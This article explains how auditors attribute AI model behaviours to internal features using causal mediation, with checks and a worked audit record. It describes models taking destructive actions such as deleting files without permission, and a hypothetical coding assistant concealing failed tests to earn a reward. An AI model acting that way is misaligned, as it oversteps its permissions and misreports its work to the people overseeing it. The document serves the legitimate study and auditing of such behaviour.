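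Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. At low strength it makes the model more likely to think of the action, and at high strength it triggers a refusal. The steering results fit this account well, but the geometric evidence is weaker. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature all represent negative emotions, but the highest cosine similarity is only 0.13, so even the closest one accounts for less than 2% of the feature direction's squared length.

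This matters for how auditors describe such features. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. If the features behave as they did in Mythos Preview, this awareness could encourage those actions, restrain them or do neither, so a developer who suppressed the features might remove a restraint.

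A larger experiment on Mythos Preview looked at destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Researchers cut real transcripts off just before such an action, then had the model continue them under different kinds of steering. Directions for positive emotions such as "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Directions for negative emotions, and for traits such as caution, had the opposite effect. In ordinary runs, the positive-emotion directions were also more active, and the negative-emotion directions less active, before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think. This is stronger evidence than steering alone, because it suggests the directions vary naturally as the steering results would lead us to expect.

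Internal evidence does not single out a component. Anthropic tested many directions and found three groups with reliable effects, which may all work by changing how much the model deliberates. If so, their effects need not add up, since a model that already deliberates before every action has little room to improve.

The company had less success explaining how training had changed these behaviours. The effects of individual features often changed during training, so an increase in a feature's activity did not show that the feature contributed more to the behaviour. For some behaviours, searching the training data for matching phrases or commands worked better, because it found examples that had directly rewarded the behaviour. A developer may be able to fix such behaviour by changing the data, without attributing it to any component.

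### What outside auditors can check

The developer ran most of these experiments. Outside organisations also test models before release, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research did for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic thanked its outside testers for often working very quickly. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it ran most evaluations itself and that outside evaluators test different versions of its models, with or without harmlessness training. Its summary of this outside testing does not mention access to weights or internal activity.

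Testing a version of a model without harmlessness training can reveal what the model is capable of, but not which component is responsible for a behaviour. To identify the component, an auditor has to read and replace the model's internal activity while it runs. Anyone with enough computing power can do this with open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, which is one reason so much of the research uses them. For a closed model, the auditor needs the developer's cooperation.

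The auditor may not need the weights. The developer could run the patches on prompts that she has written and kept private until then, and give her the score for every run. She could then calculate PIE, TIE and INT herself, and choose random components for the developer to test in the same way. She would still have to trust that the developer ran the experiment as agreed, but this arrangement would prevent the developer from choosing favourable prompts and would expose many honest mistakes.

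If an auditor has only a published claim that removing a feature reduced a behaviour, she can at least ask for the scores needed to calculate PIE and INT.

### Checks before reporting an attribution

A component can get a high score by chance, especially if a researcher has tested thousands. A random control shows what score to expect from a component unrelated to the behaviour. The controls should match the component in type, layer and typical activity, and should receive an equally strong intervention. For a group of five heads, each control should be a random group of five heads from the same layers, as in Haseeb and Tahir's experiment.

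The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. A simple test counts how many controls do at least as well as the component:

*p* = (1 + number of controls that do at least as well) / (1 + number of controls)

With ten controls, *p* cannot be lower than 1/11, or about 9%. Reaching 5% takes at least 19 controls, and reaching 1% takes at least 99. These figures apply to a component chosen in advance. If a researcher tests 14 components and reports the best one, she should compare it with the best of 14 random components, and repeat the comparison many times with new random sets.

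Shi and colleagues developed formal hypothesis tests for whole circuits in 2024. The comparison with random components applies the same idea on a smaller scale. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite that 2024 work for non-monotonicity, which means that adding components to a circuit can make it perform worse. A circuit that passes a test may therefore fail after a researcher adds another component, even one that belongs there.

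A second check is to test the component on unseen prompts. If a researcher uses the same prompts to find the best component and to measure its effect, the score will tend to be too high, because the search favours components that happened to do well on those prompts. She should set some prompts aside before the search begins, ideally ones that differ from the rest in ways that matter for the model's use, such as topic, language or length. The Alan Turing Institute's *Causal Mediation Analysis in Language Models*, a short guide for people assessing AI systems, warns that causal relationships may not carry over to other domains, tasks or model versions.

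Anthropic ran many of its experiments on early versions of Mythos Preview, which is reasonable when the aim is to catch problems during training. But the effects of features changed as training went on, so an attribution from an early version needs to be tested again on the released version.

The third check is stability. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues (2024) and Méloux and colleagues (2026) when they note that evaluations of circuits vary a lot with the ablation method, the type of prompt and the sample of data. A confidence interval for one component's score does not capture this variation, because it takes the choice of component for granted. To include it, a researcher can repeat the whole search:

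1. Draw a new set of prompt pairs from the original set, with replacement, so that some pairs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Run the search again on the new set and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this at least 100 times, and report how often each component appears.
4. Repeat the search with another ablation method and another type of comparison prompt.

Suppose feature F is among the top ten in 95% of the samples, and feature H in 40%. An auditor can say with some confidence that F matters on prompts of this kind. H may be a false lead, or it may be one of several interchangeable features, and which one the search finds varies between samples. Patching H together with the features that appear in its place would help distinguish these explanations.

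None of these checks tests for interactions. A component can have a larger effect than every random control, have the same effect on unseen prompts and appear in every sample, and still do almost nothing without the rest of the network. The researcher also needs the four runs and at least some tests of components in groups.

### A worked audit record

Suppose an auditor is investigating a coding assistant that sometimes conceals a failed test. In the target prompt, a test fails and the instructions promise a reward if all tests pass. The comparison prompt is the same but promises no reward. The behaviour measure *Y* is the log-odds that the assistant conceals the failure rather than reporting it. A search has led the auditor to feature F, which an automatic labelling tool describes as "avoiding suspicion". She runs the model four times on this pair of prompts:

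| Run | *Y* | Probability of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison prompt, *Y(a')* | −3 | 4.7% |
| Comparison prompt, F at its target value, *Y(a', F(a))* | −2 | 11.9% |
| Target prompt, F at its comparison value, *Y(a, F(a'))* | −1 | 26.9% |
| Target prompt, *Y(a)* | 3 | 95.3% |

From these scores she calculates:

- TE = 3 − (−3) = 6
- PIE = −2 − (−3) = 1
- PDE = −1 − (−3) = 2
- INT = 3 − (−2) − (−1) + (−3) = 3
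- TIE = 3 − (−1) = 4

Three quarters of the effect of removing F depends on what the rest of the network is doing. With F removed, the assistant still conceals the failure 27% of the time, nearly six times as often as on the comparison prompt.

The auditor then tests feature G, from the same layer. "Removing" a feature again means giving it its comparison value:

| Features removed from the target run | *Y* | Fall in *Y* | Probability of concealment |
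|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 95.3% |
| F | −1 | 4 | 26.9% |
| G | 1 | 2 | 73.1% |
| F and G | −1.5 | 4.5 | 18.2% |

The cross-interaction is xINT = 4.5 − 4 − 2 = −1.5. Removing G lowers *Y* by 2 when F is present but by only 0.5 when F is absent. Most of G's effect on *Y* therefore depends on F being present, so G is not a backup for F.

Disabling F and G together reduces concealment to 18.2%, almost four times the baseline of 4.7%. The remaining 1.5 points of log-odds come from other parts of the network that respond to the promised reward. An auditor who had not removed both features together might miss this, because F's TIE of 4 and G's TIE of 2 add up to exactly the total effect of 6. The auditor might then report that the two features explain the whole behaviour and that disabling them would return concealment to baseline.

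G also accounts for some of F's interaction with its bypass. F's effect is 4 when everything else has target values, 2.5 when only G has its comparison value, and 1 when everything else does. Taking G out first therefore removes half of the interaction. The other half involves components that the auditor has not identified. (If she took those out first, G's part might be different.)

The numbers justify a finding such as this:

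> On this pair of prompts, removing feature F reduces the probability that the assistant conceals a failed test from 95% to 27%. Adding F alone to the comparison prompt has a much smaller effect, raising the probability from 5% to 12%. In log-odds, three quarters of the effect of removing F depends on other activity that the target prompt produces, including feature G. Removing both F and G still leaves a probability of 18%, so other components also contribute.

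They do not justify this one:

> Feature F, which represents avoiding suspicion, causes the assistant to conceal failed tests and accounts for two thirds of the behaviour. Disabling it removes the assistant's motive for concealment.

The two-thirds figure is TIE divided by TE, which assigns the whole interaction to F. PIE divided by TE would give one sixth. The label "avoiding suspicion" comes from text on which the feature is active, and the four runs do not test it. They also do not show that the assistant has a motive, or that F is where the motive is. The second statement is about failed tests in general, but the record covers only one pair of prompts.

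To extend the first finding beyond this pair, the auditor would repeat the runs on unseen pairs, calculate INT for each, and compare F with random features from the same layer. If the developer plans to disable F and G, the auditor should test the edited model on ordinary coding tasks, because the record doesn't show what else these features do. She should then keep looking for whatever produces the remaining 18% with F and G disabled, because a component that looked unimportant in the intact model may have a larger effect without them.
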